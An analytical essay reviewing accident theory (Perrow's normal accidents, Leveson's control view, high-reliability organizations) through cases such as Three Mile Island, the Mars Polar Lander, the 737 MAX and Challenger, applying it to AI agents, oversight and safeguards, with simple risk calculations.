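At two minutes, emergency pumps automatically began to force water into the reactor, as designed. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the reactor's core because, as NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, the vessel was always full in normal operation. They relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising, which seemed to mean that the system had too much water, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill up. So at about four and a half minutes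 they overrode the safeguard and cut back the emergency water. According to Perrow, the designers had not imagined that pockets of steam in the system could make the readings misleading.

Eight minutes into the accident, an operator found the closed valves on the backup lines and opened them, which fixed one fault but not the leak. Between about 75 and 100 minutes, the operators switched off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating badly because the pressure was low. The core then overheated. A little over two hours in, someone who had just arrived in the control room suspected the relief valve, and the operators closed a second valve behind it. More than half the core melted.

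Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. The NRC's bulletin, written eight days after the accident, lists six potential failures. The outermost safeguard held, but Perrow thinks it came close to failing. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

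Every accident could still have a technical remedy. A light showing the valve's actual position or a water-level gauge might have prevented the meltdown, and plants did improve their instruments afterwards. But nobody had thought the gauge necessary until the water level in the vessel fell during the accident.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, agrees with Perrow that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, but she thinks he was wrong to treat accidents as failures that spread from one part to another. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, distinguishes reliability from safety, which people often confuse. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses,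 and only a whole system can have it. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbours, and a plant that is never built is safe but makes nothing. The Chernobyl accident happened even though reactors of that design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Engineers identify the constraints that the system must always satisfy. For example, a high-voltage source must never be on while its access door is open, and aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. A controller, which may be a person, a program, a manager or a regulator, must enforce each constraint. An accident happens when no controller enforces one of these constraints, whether or not any part has failed.

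In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) writes that a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and an accurate model of how it works. At Three Mile Island, the operators had the goal of keeping the core cool and could have stopped the leak at any time. But they had no way to see the water level, so their mental model of the reactor was wrong. Their actions would have been sensible if the valve had been closed and the vessel full.

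This analysis also covers the people with authority over the control room. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's programme to return to the Moon, from Congress down to the engineers. In their model, pushing for faster development caused so much rework that it shortened the schedule by less than 2%, and it made the resulting design much less safe. A model built only from the failure rates of parts would not have shown these effects.

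### A lander whose parts met their specifications

Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, which was the signal to shut down the descent engines, according to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews. When the legs unfolded high above the surface, the movement probably made the sensors send a brief false signal, which the software stored as a landing. The software began using the touchdown data about 130 feet up and switched off the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour, according to estimates in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*.

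Leveson and colleagues argue that no part failed. Noise from the legs was normal and expected. The software treated the signal as a landing because the programmers had been told it would mean that, and the engines stopped on command. The designers had not accounted for how the legs and the software would affect each other.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, investigated the loss. Its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives only a probable cause because the lander sent no data during its descent, but the board had little doubt about that cause. The report also states that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". The journalist Graham Warwick reported that engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly in a test, so the test missed the false signals, and that nobody repeated it with the right wiring. So the software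 may have met its written requirements without doing what its designers wanted, and people certainly made mistakes. But Leveson's main point holds, because more reliable parts would not have helped, and backup copies of the same software would also have turned off the engines.

The accident fits Perrow's theory less well, because somebody had foreseen it. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft that September, more than 50 JPL experts reviewed how the landing could go wrong and listed a premature touchdown signal as one possibility. The contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them. In Leveson's terms, this was a failure of feedback. The people responsible for catching the problem had a wrong model of the software, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did of the reactor.

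The accident also had an easy technical fix, since the software could have discarded any touchdown signal from before the final stage of the descent. So an accident can have a technical fix even when every part meets its specification. But the lander shows that engineers can't find all the fixes by improving one part at a time.

### How good is Perrow's chart?

Leveson and colleagues object that many systems at the top right of Perrow's chart have excellent safety records, when they should have the worst if complexity and tight coupling caused most accidents. Airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues add that manufacturing is at the bottom left, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. This last example is unfair, since Perrow put chemical plants at the top right.

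Leveson and colleagues make a better objection: Perrow's chart compares systems with very different hazards. Perrow listed transforming materials as a feature of risky systems. Bakeries and refineries both do this, and he explained the bakery's safety by calling its process linear. Leveson and colleagues reply that even a very complex bakery would not blow up the surrounding area, because it contains little that can explode. A fair test would have to compare systems that could do similar kinds of harm.

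The chart also gives each industry a single position, although engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make each system. Spacecraft are at the top right of the chart, but according to Leveson and colleagues, their designers are very conservative and keep the parts loosely coupled.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, dispute Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. They say he considered only one way to make a system safer, which was adding backups (redundancy). Backups do make a system more complex, but engineers can also use less dangerous materials, simplify the design, or separate the parts so that problems cannot spread, and these changes often make the system less complex. Engineers also don't have to foresee every combination of failures. A ship's designer, for example, can provide lifeboats without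 knowing what will sink the ship.

This is a strong reply to the view that every safety measure adds complexity, but it is slightly unfair to Perrow, who recommended some of the same changes. He complained, for instance, that there was no engineering reason to store spent nuclear fuel on top of reactors. The two sides agree that simpler, looser designs tend to be less efficient, and differ mostly about whether anyone will make the changes. Leveson sees a trade-off that engineers and managers can learn to make well, but Perrow expected owners to keep choosing efficiency because much of the harm from an accident falls on other people.

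### Organizations with good records

Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts took the opposite approach to Perrow's and studied organizations that had avoided disaster, such as US air traffic control, aircraft carriers and electricity grids. They called these high-reliability organizations. People in them worried constantly about failure, learned from small mistakes, and let those with the most expertise make decisions in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. If the researchers were right, a well-run organization could avoid accidents even in the kind of system where Perrow thought them inevitable.

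Critics have found several problems with this research. Dulac and colleagues point out that Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Since a hazardous activity could in principle fail at any second, almost every organization still in business would qualify. Leveson and colleagues add that choosing organizations for their good records cannot show which habits produced those records. Most of the organizations also had unusual advantages. They used stable technology that they understood almost completely, and safety was either their purpose or, on an aircraft carrier in peacetime, easy to put first.

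The organizations may also never have been tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so they have time to correct mistakes. Similarly, the sailor's veto is safe because the sea around a carrier is nearly empty and a plane can go round again. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly towards another plane taking off from a crossing runway, and Leveson and colleagues mention such near misses. Air traffic control is therefore good evidence that engineers can loosen the coupling in a dangerous system, but poor evidence that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe. This means that Perrow was right about coupling and too pessimistic about what people can do about it.

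The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the accidents and near misses of the US nuclear forces. According to Perrow, who was not neutral, Sagan found that high-reliability theory did poorly. Training was ineffective, units often failed to learn from accidents, and group interests and the pressure to get things done took priority over safety. Leveson and colleagues call Sagan's collection masterful but think it supports either theory. A reader can see in it a long series of lucky escapes or a system robust enough to survive all of them. I think the near misses are strong evidence against the claim that these organizations were good at learning. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of an accidental detonation, because that also depends on how the weapons were designed.

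### The airline record

Commercial aviation is the hardest case for Perrow's theory. A jet in flight is complex, and it is tightly coupled because the crew can't pause it to work out a problem. Yet Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimate that the risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a roughly fortyfold improvement. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, up from one in 2023. Around the turn of the century, Perrow wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month, though he also acknowledged that flying had become about as safe as anything risky can be.

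The sociologist John Downer tries to explain this record in his book *Rational Accidents*. He argues that nobody could have shown in advance, by tests or calculations, that jetliners would be as reliable as they are. Manufacturers made them reliable by learning from experience. Airliners fly an enormous number of hours, investigators study each crash in detail, and manufacturers change their designs slowly, so lessons from one model usually apply to the next. The industry therefore owes much of its present safety to past accidents. Downer doubts that nuclear power can repeat this, because there are few reactors, their designs differ, and nobody would tolerate as many disasters as the learning would require.

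If Downer is right, aviation shows that the risk of accidents in a complex, tightly coupled system can become low enough for nearly everyone to accept, but not that a new technology can start out that safe. Aviation's safety record is also partly a social achievement, since it depended on regulators who could ground aircraft and on companies willing to forgo some tempting innovations. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show that the industry can lose this discipline.

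### Can anyone test "inevitable"?

Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or the falling number of crashes proves his opponents right. Neither does, because an accident can be inevitable without happening soon. Suppose a system has a constant one-in-a-million chance of an accident each year. An accident is certain eventually, but the system has a 99.99% chance of getting through its first century without one. Perrow could be right about such a system even though it is much safer than most things people do.

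The theory is also difficult to test because it is hard to tell which accidents count as system accidents. Perrow denied that Chernobyl was one, because he thought designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes there, as they had at Bhopal and in the Challenger disaster. But Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also use Chernobyl as an example of parts that worked as designed and interacted badly. If experts can't agree on how to classify such a well-known accident, counting system accidents can do little to test the theory.

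Perrow saw a similar problem with his chart. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admits he may have judged some systems simple or loosely coupled because he already knew they had few accidents. If so, the chart would partly be a record of past accidents presented as an explanation of them.

A more modest version of the theory can be tested. Researchers could measure the complexity and coupling of particular designs beforehand, then check whether the more complex and tightly coupled ones have more accidents than others with similar hazards. Perrow reports that one study did roughly this for chemical plants and supported him. Such evidence could show that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents, but not that some risk is unavoidable or that the unavoidable risk is too high to accept.

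Perrow's theory is therefore a good argument that the risk of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems can't be reduced to zero. It also gives a reason to doubt that adding safeguards can make the risk as low as we like, if each safeguard creates new interactions. But the airline record is better evidence than the theory on whether the risk can be low enough.

### Applying the theory to AI

Bianchi and colleagues placed AI on Perrow's chart, judging AI models to be highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems at the time connected one model to another. They expected this to change, and it has, as developers now routinely let AI agents run code, call other models and operate business software.

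One of their examples is machine translation. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each step before the next one began. A modern neural network does the whole job at once, so engineers have no intermediate results to check. They also mention GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. This is weaker evidence, because having many parameters is not the same as having many parts that can fail separately and combine in surprising ways.

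Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's, availability and incompleteness. Availability means that almost anyone can run an AI model, whereas very few people can build a reactor. Incompleteness means that AI models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do badly on unfamiliar data. Both properties matter for risk, but neither has much to do with how parts interact. A model that gets an unfamiliar case wrong is closer to what Perrow called a component failure. Their practical advice follows Perrow more closely. If a language model can control a car, they suggest adding a screen where the user confirms each operation, which would loosen the coupling.

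Dobbe starts from Leveson instead. He applies seven of her lessons to AI:

1. Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system.
2. An accident involves the whole system, including its people and institutions, and a chain of events is too simple a way to describe it.
3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk.
4. Operators' errors are a product of the environment they work in.
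5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe, because the serious mistakes are usually in the requirements.
6. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, but the drift is predictable and can be prevented or detected.
7. Blame gets in the way of safety.

The clearest example of the fourth lesson is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Most news coverage focused on the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. US investigators also named her behaviour as the probable cause, but they found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly, and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does the work. Replacing the driver with a more conscientious one would not have fixed these problems.

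Dobbe's third lesson is the most debatable. He is right that a low estimated probability of failure does not by itself prevent anything, and that developers should state what the system must never do. But someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough, and that seems hard to do without at least a rough estimate of how likely an accident is. The sixth lesson is more optimistic than anything in Perrow, since it implies that good monitoring can catch the drift in time. But Dobbe also writes that it would be naive to expect the methods to transfer straightforwardly to AI, and that they may be most useful for deciding when not to use AI.

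Kroll and colleagues attack techno-solutionism most directly. They argue that most work on AI safety tries to improve individual parts, with better models, filters and benchmarks. They say organizations can improve safety but "never solve" it, because it takes continual effort and maintenance. Most of the neglected lessons they list are about how companies underestimate risks, rush, suppress bad news, and blame users for design faults.

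They don't really argue for the word "never", and their own evidence counts against Perrow's view. They call it a misconception that disasters come from unforeseeable interactions, since in the cases they examined people usually knew about the hazard and failed to act on it. If so, those accidents were preventable, and money, hierarchy or haste kept people from preventing them. This is a good reason to expect accidents to continue, but it differs from Perrow's and leaves more room for improvement.

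Kroll and colleagues' best example of success also supports the fairly modest goal of limiting failures rather than eliminating them. Large internet companies keep complicated, constantly changing services running through a practice called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance on how much downtime they will accept, and if a service exceeds that limit, the engineers can hold back new features until it recovers. The method combines technical tools with an agreement about who can delay new features, and Kroll and colleagues note that it works only as long as the company's leaders stick to that agreement.

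### Which features of AI fit

AI systems fit the complexity half of Perrow's theory well. Developers can see what a model does but only partly understand why, which matches two of his signs of complexity, indirect information and limited understanding. A single model may also do several jobs at once, so one flaw shows up in all of them.

Interaction accidents can happen in routine work. Suppose a company uses one AI agent to keep its supplier records up to date and another to check each payment against those records. The first agent finds an old email with out-of-date bank details and copies them into the record. The second agent compares the next payment with the record, finds that they match, and approves it. The money goes to the wrong account, even though both agents did what they were supposed to do. A more accurate checker would not have helped, because the record itself was wrong.

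Coupling depends much more on how people use the system. A chatbot whose user reads the answer and then decides what to do is loosely coupled. The payment system is tightly coupled if it sends money at once, and much less so if every change of bank details waits a day for a phone call to the supplier. Delays, confirmations and undo buttons are easy to build in software, which supports Leveson's view that tight coupling is usually a choice. But companies often use AI agents to avoid waiting for people, so they may remove these delays and checks first.

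Connections between organizations can also spread failures. In 2000, computers around the world were expected to fail because of the way they stored dates. Perrow found it reassuring that the failures that did occur stayed isolated, although a great deal of repair work had been done beforehand. In 2024, however, a faulty update to a security program crashed computers in many countries on the same day and, as Kroll and colleagues note, disrupted transport and financial markets. Many companies now rely on the same few AI models, so a bad update to one of them could cause problems in many places at once.

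Some AI accidents have little to do with Perrow's theory. If a model gives a patient the wrong dose and nobody checks it, a part has failed, and a better model or a second check may be enough to prevent a repeat. Perrow would have expected most AI accidents to be of this kind.

Airlines became safe by flying similar aircraft for decades and learning from each crash. AI developers replace their models every few months, so what they learn from an accident with one model may not apply to the next.

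## How safeguards can cause or invite accidents

A safeguard can help cause an accident directly, as the stuck relief valve did at Three Mile Island, or indirectly, by changing how people behave. Operators may check less carefully, drivers may speed up, and managers may cut other precautions because nothing has gone wrong so far. Whether these effects are large enough to cancel a safeguard's benefit varies a lot, but critics of technical safeguards often show only that the effects exist.

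### The zirconium plates in Fermi 1

The Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which flowed up through the fuel from the bottom of the vessel. Late in the design, someone pointed out that in a meltdown the molten fuel might collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. According to the nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the designers therefore added a cone to spread the fuel out. They covered it with plates of zirconium, which has a high melting point.

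Two of the six plates later came loose, as the plant's engineers found when they inspected the vessel (Costello, 1969, *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*). In October 1966 a loose plate blocked the inlets of several fuel assemblies. Two of those assemblies lost about 97% of their coolant, and roughly 40% of one and 25% of the other melted (Lochbaum, 2013, *Meltdown Proof*). The reactor was producing only about 31 megawatts of heat at the time (Tashimo, 1970, *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work*), less than a sixth of what its licence allowed.

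Other safeguards worked. Radiation monitors closed the building's vents automatically, and the operators shut the reactor down. But the staff had seen warning signs since June, when the sodium leaving one assembly was 20 to 25% hotter than the rest. By August the difference was over 40%. They suspected faulty thermometers and rearranged some of the fuel to check.

Engineers later decided that the accident the plates were meant for, a complete loss of coolant flow, could not happen, so the plates had added a hazard without removing one. The plant removed the remaining plates. Most later reactors of this type have coolant inlets with holes in the sides, which a loose part can't easily cover, according to Touran (2022).

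### MCAS and the faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could push it higher still and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, Boeing addressed this with MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by independent experts for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the purpose of MCAS as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s, so MCAS was only partly a safeguard.

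The aircraft had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave a falsely high reading. According to the FAA (2020), MCAS then pushed the nose down, and did so again five seconds after each correction the pilots made with the trim switch. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its position, and eventually the pilots could no longer hold the nose up. The two crashes killed 346 people.

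Several checks could have caught the problem. A message warning pilots when the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but the House committee says Boeing never told the FAA. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing cited the system's good record on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. Shepardson and Freed (2019) reported in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* that an international panel of regulators found MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents.

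Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle gets too high, and with no more force than the pilots can counter. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* stresses that only small changes were needed to make a false activation harmless.

Requiring the sensors to agree means that more real problems are missed. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm on one flight in 1,000 and would miss one real problem in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to one flight in a million but roughly doubles the misses, to one in 500. This is a good trade-off for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. Airline pilots would rarely meet the situation MCAS was designed for, but the original version could cause a crash on any flight with a faulty sensor.

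### Leaving the checking to someone else

People, unlike sensors, may become careless when they know they have backup. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear plants. Sagan, who had studied near misses in the US nuclear forces, replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. One guard might be working with the attackers and could defeat the whole force, making that guard a common cause of failure. Guards might also leave the hard work to each other, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who felt well protected might take on more risk, which he called overcompensation.

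A 1968 experiment suggests how strong shirking and similar effects can be. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it. If people in groups of three had acted independently, someone would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups, but this happened in only three of the eight groups, making a group less reliable than one person. However, the people in each group were strangers with no duty to look out for fires, and each could see the others sitting calmly.

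Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that Sagan had shown only that shirking could make extra guards useless, not that it does. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried milder versions, in which each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. These assumptions give the following chances that at least one guard succeeds:

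| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless on Sagan's assumption and almost perfect on the mildest one. Bunn knew of no public data that would show which assumption is closer to the truth, though he thought the mock attacks that plants already stage could provide some. He also wrote that adding guards could help. Some guards said they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight.

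Later models also give conflicting results on shirking. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's effects and found that common-cause failures made extra guards backfire, while shirking mostly wasted effort and made the common-cause failures worse. *Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model, found that free-riding, a form of shirking, could by itself make a more redundant system less reliable.

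If two checkers work independently, each would have to become far more careless than one working alone before the second stopped helping. Suppose one reviewer misses one error in 100. If a second joined and each then missed almost one in ten, the pair would still miss fewer errors than the first reviewer did alone. People in the smoke experiment did so badly because they were watching each other. A company that wants two people to check an AI system's work should therefore probably hide each one's verdict from the other until both have decided.

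### Operators who fall out of practice

Automation can also make operators less able to take over when it fails, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, including the emergencies. The operator has to watch a machine that nearly always works, and people can't stay attentive to one for much more than half an hour. When it fails, the operator must take over with skills that have declined from lack of use. The machine may also have hidden a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault was too big to control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

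Some skills fade faster than others. In a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, airline pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible example from medicine in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes between the periods may have contributed to the drop.

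Automation usually still improves safety when it erodes operators' skill, but it can leave more risk than engineers expect. Suppose a person working alone mishandles 20% of emergencies. Automation then handles 99% of emergencies correctly and leaves the rest to the person, who is now so out of practice that they mishandle half of them. The overall failure rate falls from 20% to 0.5%. An engineer who assumed the operator was as skilled as before would have predicted 0.2%, underestimating the remaining risk by a factor of 2.5.

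People also change how they supervise AI agents as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving each step. The figures don't show whether they missed more mistakes, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it.

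Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) argue in *The Missing Variable* that having a second AI system do some of the monitoring may raise the overall risk. Their example is a station that refuels ships with liquid hydrogen, where an AI system warns staff if escaping gas is about to become flammable. By the usual calculation, adding a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data makes the station safer. But Flehmig and colleagues argue that staff may not understand the monitor, or may not know which system to believe when the two disagree.

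This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They propose adjusting the calculated risk by a factor of up to two, depending on how well the people, the technology and the organization fit together. If that factor is a multiplier and equals one before the monitor is added, a monitor that cuts the technical risk by more than half can't raise the total risk.

### Drivers with better brakes

Risk compensation is the tendency to act less carefully when one feels better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made it famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), a study of the safety devices that US law began to require in cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman compared actual deaths with a forecast based on earlier trends and found no overall reduction. His figures over time suggested that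 the devices had saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful. Critics objected that his forecast was unreliable and that his data included vehicles the rules did not cover.

A study of Munich taxis in the 1980s tested the idea more directly. Some of a company's taxis had anti-lock brakes, which help a driver steer while braking hard, and the rest were the same except for the brakes. The fleet had 747 accidents over three years. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been due to chance. Observers rode along without telling the drivers why, and found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less well.

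Studies of seat belts, however, mostly found little evidence that drivers compensate for the added protection by taking more risks. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, Adrian Lund and Paul Zador (1984) compared its drivers with those in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, and found no sign that the Newfoundland drivers had begun to drive more dangerously. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied belt laws across the United States and found that greater belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence of compensation.

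These results are consistent with each other if compensation depends on what drivers notice and what they gain. Drivers can notice better brakes at every corner, and taxi drivers earn more by driving faster. A seat belt doesn't change how the car handles and helps only in a crash.

The increase in risky behaviour that would cancel a safeguard depends on how good the safeguard is. Suppose drivers would have 1,000 accidents without a device that prevents 20% of them, leaving 800. If they drive 10% more dangerously, meaning that they get into 10% more situations that could cause an accident, they will have 880, so the device still helps. It takes a 25% increase to bring the total back to 1,000. In general, for a safeguard that stops a share s of accidents, the increase that cancels it is:

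s / (1 − s).

Riskier behavior would have to increase accident risk by 100% to cancel a safeguard that stops half of all accidents, and by 900% to cancel one that stops nine in ten. Risk compensation is therefore much more likely to cancel a weak safeguard than a strong one.

The total can hide a transfer of risk, however. If seat belts would halve deaths in cars on their own but also make driving 10% more dangerous for everyone, 80 deaths in cars fall to 44, while 20 pedestrian deaths rise to 22. Far fewer people die overall, but pedestrians, whom belts don't protect, are worse off.

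AI developers can compensate too, by releasing a more capable system because its safeguards seem good. This is part of the argument that safety lets AI grow more dangerous before it fails. An AI company is more like the taxi driver than someone wearing a seat belt, because it can see what its safeguards allow it to do and earns money by doing it.

### Drift towards the boundary

An organization can lose its safeguards gradually, without anyone deciding to give them up. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organization moving within three boundaries. If it crosses the first it goes bankrupt, if it crosses the second its staff can't cope with the work, and if it crosses the third it has an accident. Managers try to cut costs and staff look for easier ways to work. Both push the organization towards the accident boundary, and nobody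 knows exactly where that is.

Defence in depth makes that boundary even harder to see. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, so that one hazard in 1,000 causes an accident. If the staff stop using one of the safeguards, the risk rises tenfold, to one in 100. A plant that meets ten such hazards a year would still have an accident only about once a decade, so its staff could work for years without one and conclude that the third safeguard was unnecessary.

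The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a slow change of this kind behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. After some earlier flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the rings, which the design did not allow for. But the shuttle always came back, and each time they accepted a little more damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each joint also had a second O-ring, and people still took comfort from it after NASA officially stopped counting on it as a backup in 1982.

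The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued against flying in such cold weather. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), by then they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas earlier someone would have had to prove that it was safe. The shuttle's 24 earlier flights were weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, there would be a 62% chance of 24 successes in a row.

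Vaughan argued that the managers sincerely thought the launch was safe and were not knowingly risking lives. Her account is convincing for the years of drift but less so for the last night, when engineers who knew the seals well were asking the managers to wait.

Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of drift: commercial or political pressure, false confidence from past success, organizational divisions that keep bad news from the people in charge, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee. They use the 737 MAX as an example of the fourth cause. According to the House committee, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the aircraft to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. The committee also blamed complacency brought on by the excellent safety record of US airlines, so the success of earlier safeguards may have weakened later ones.

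Barkett and colleagues see all four causes at AI companies. The companies compete to release models and treat each release without a catastrophe as a reason to trust the next. Safety researchers' warnings may not reach the people who decide on a release, and the companies largely write and enforce their own safety rules. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and to give the power to stop the release to people who don't report to those who want to release quickly.

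Barkett and colleagues admit that they have only thin evidence that AI companies are already drifting. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but companies might also rewrite their policies because they are learning from experience. Barkett and colleagues sensibly suggest checking whether the changes tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' releases.

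They also say that their historical cases show how drift works, but not how often it ends in failure. They chose three of the most thoroughly investigated failures of the past half-century. If 90% of organizations that have a disaster drifted beforehand, but 90% of those that never have one drift too, then knowing that an organization has drifted doesn't help predict whether it will have a disaster.

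Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in all five industries it covered. If drift is that common and disasters are rare, drift must usually end without disaster, because someone corrects it, the remaining safeguards hold, or the organization is lucky. Only a study that chose organizations before anyone knew their outcomes could show how much is due to luck.

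### When one more safeguard helps

An extra safeguard lowers the risk if it prevents more accidents than it causes, including those it causes by changing people's behaviour. Let R be the risk without it, s the share of accidents it stops, b the factor by which people's changed behaviour multiplies the hazards, and c the chance that the safeguard itself causes an accident. The new risk is approximately:

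b(1 − s)R + c.

A safeguard that makes a dangerous system safer can add risk to one that is already safe. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of accidents but makes people less careful, which raises the remaining risk by 50%. If the original risk was one in 100, the safeguard is worth adding as long as its own chance of causing an accident is below about one in 118. If the original risk was one in a million, that chance must be below about one in 1.2 million.

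This also limits how many safeguards are worth adding. Suppose the risk starts at one in 100 and behaviour does not change. Each safeguard independently stops 90% of the accidents that reach it, but has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an accident that the others can't stop. The risks, per 100,000, are then:

| Safeguards | From the original hazard | From the safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
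| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 5.01 |

The first three safeguards make the system 250 times safer, but each one after that makes it slightly more dangerous, whereas extra layers with a common cause of failure would eventually just stop helping. So a developer can't make the risk as low as they like by adding safeguards of this kind, even if the safeguards never fail together.

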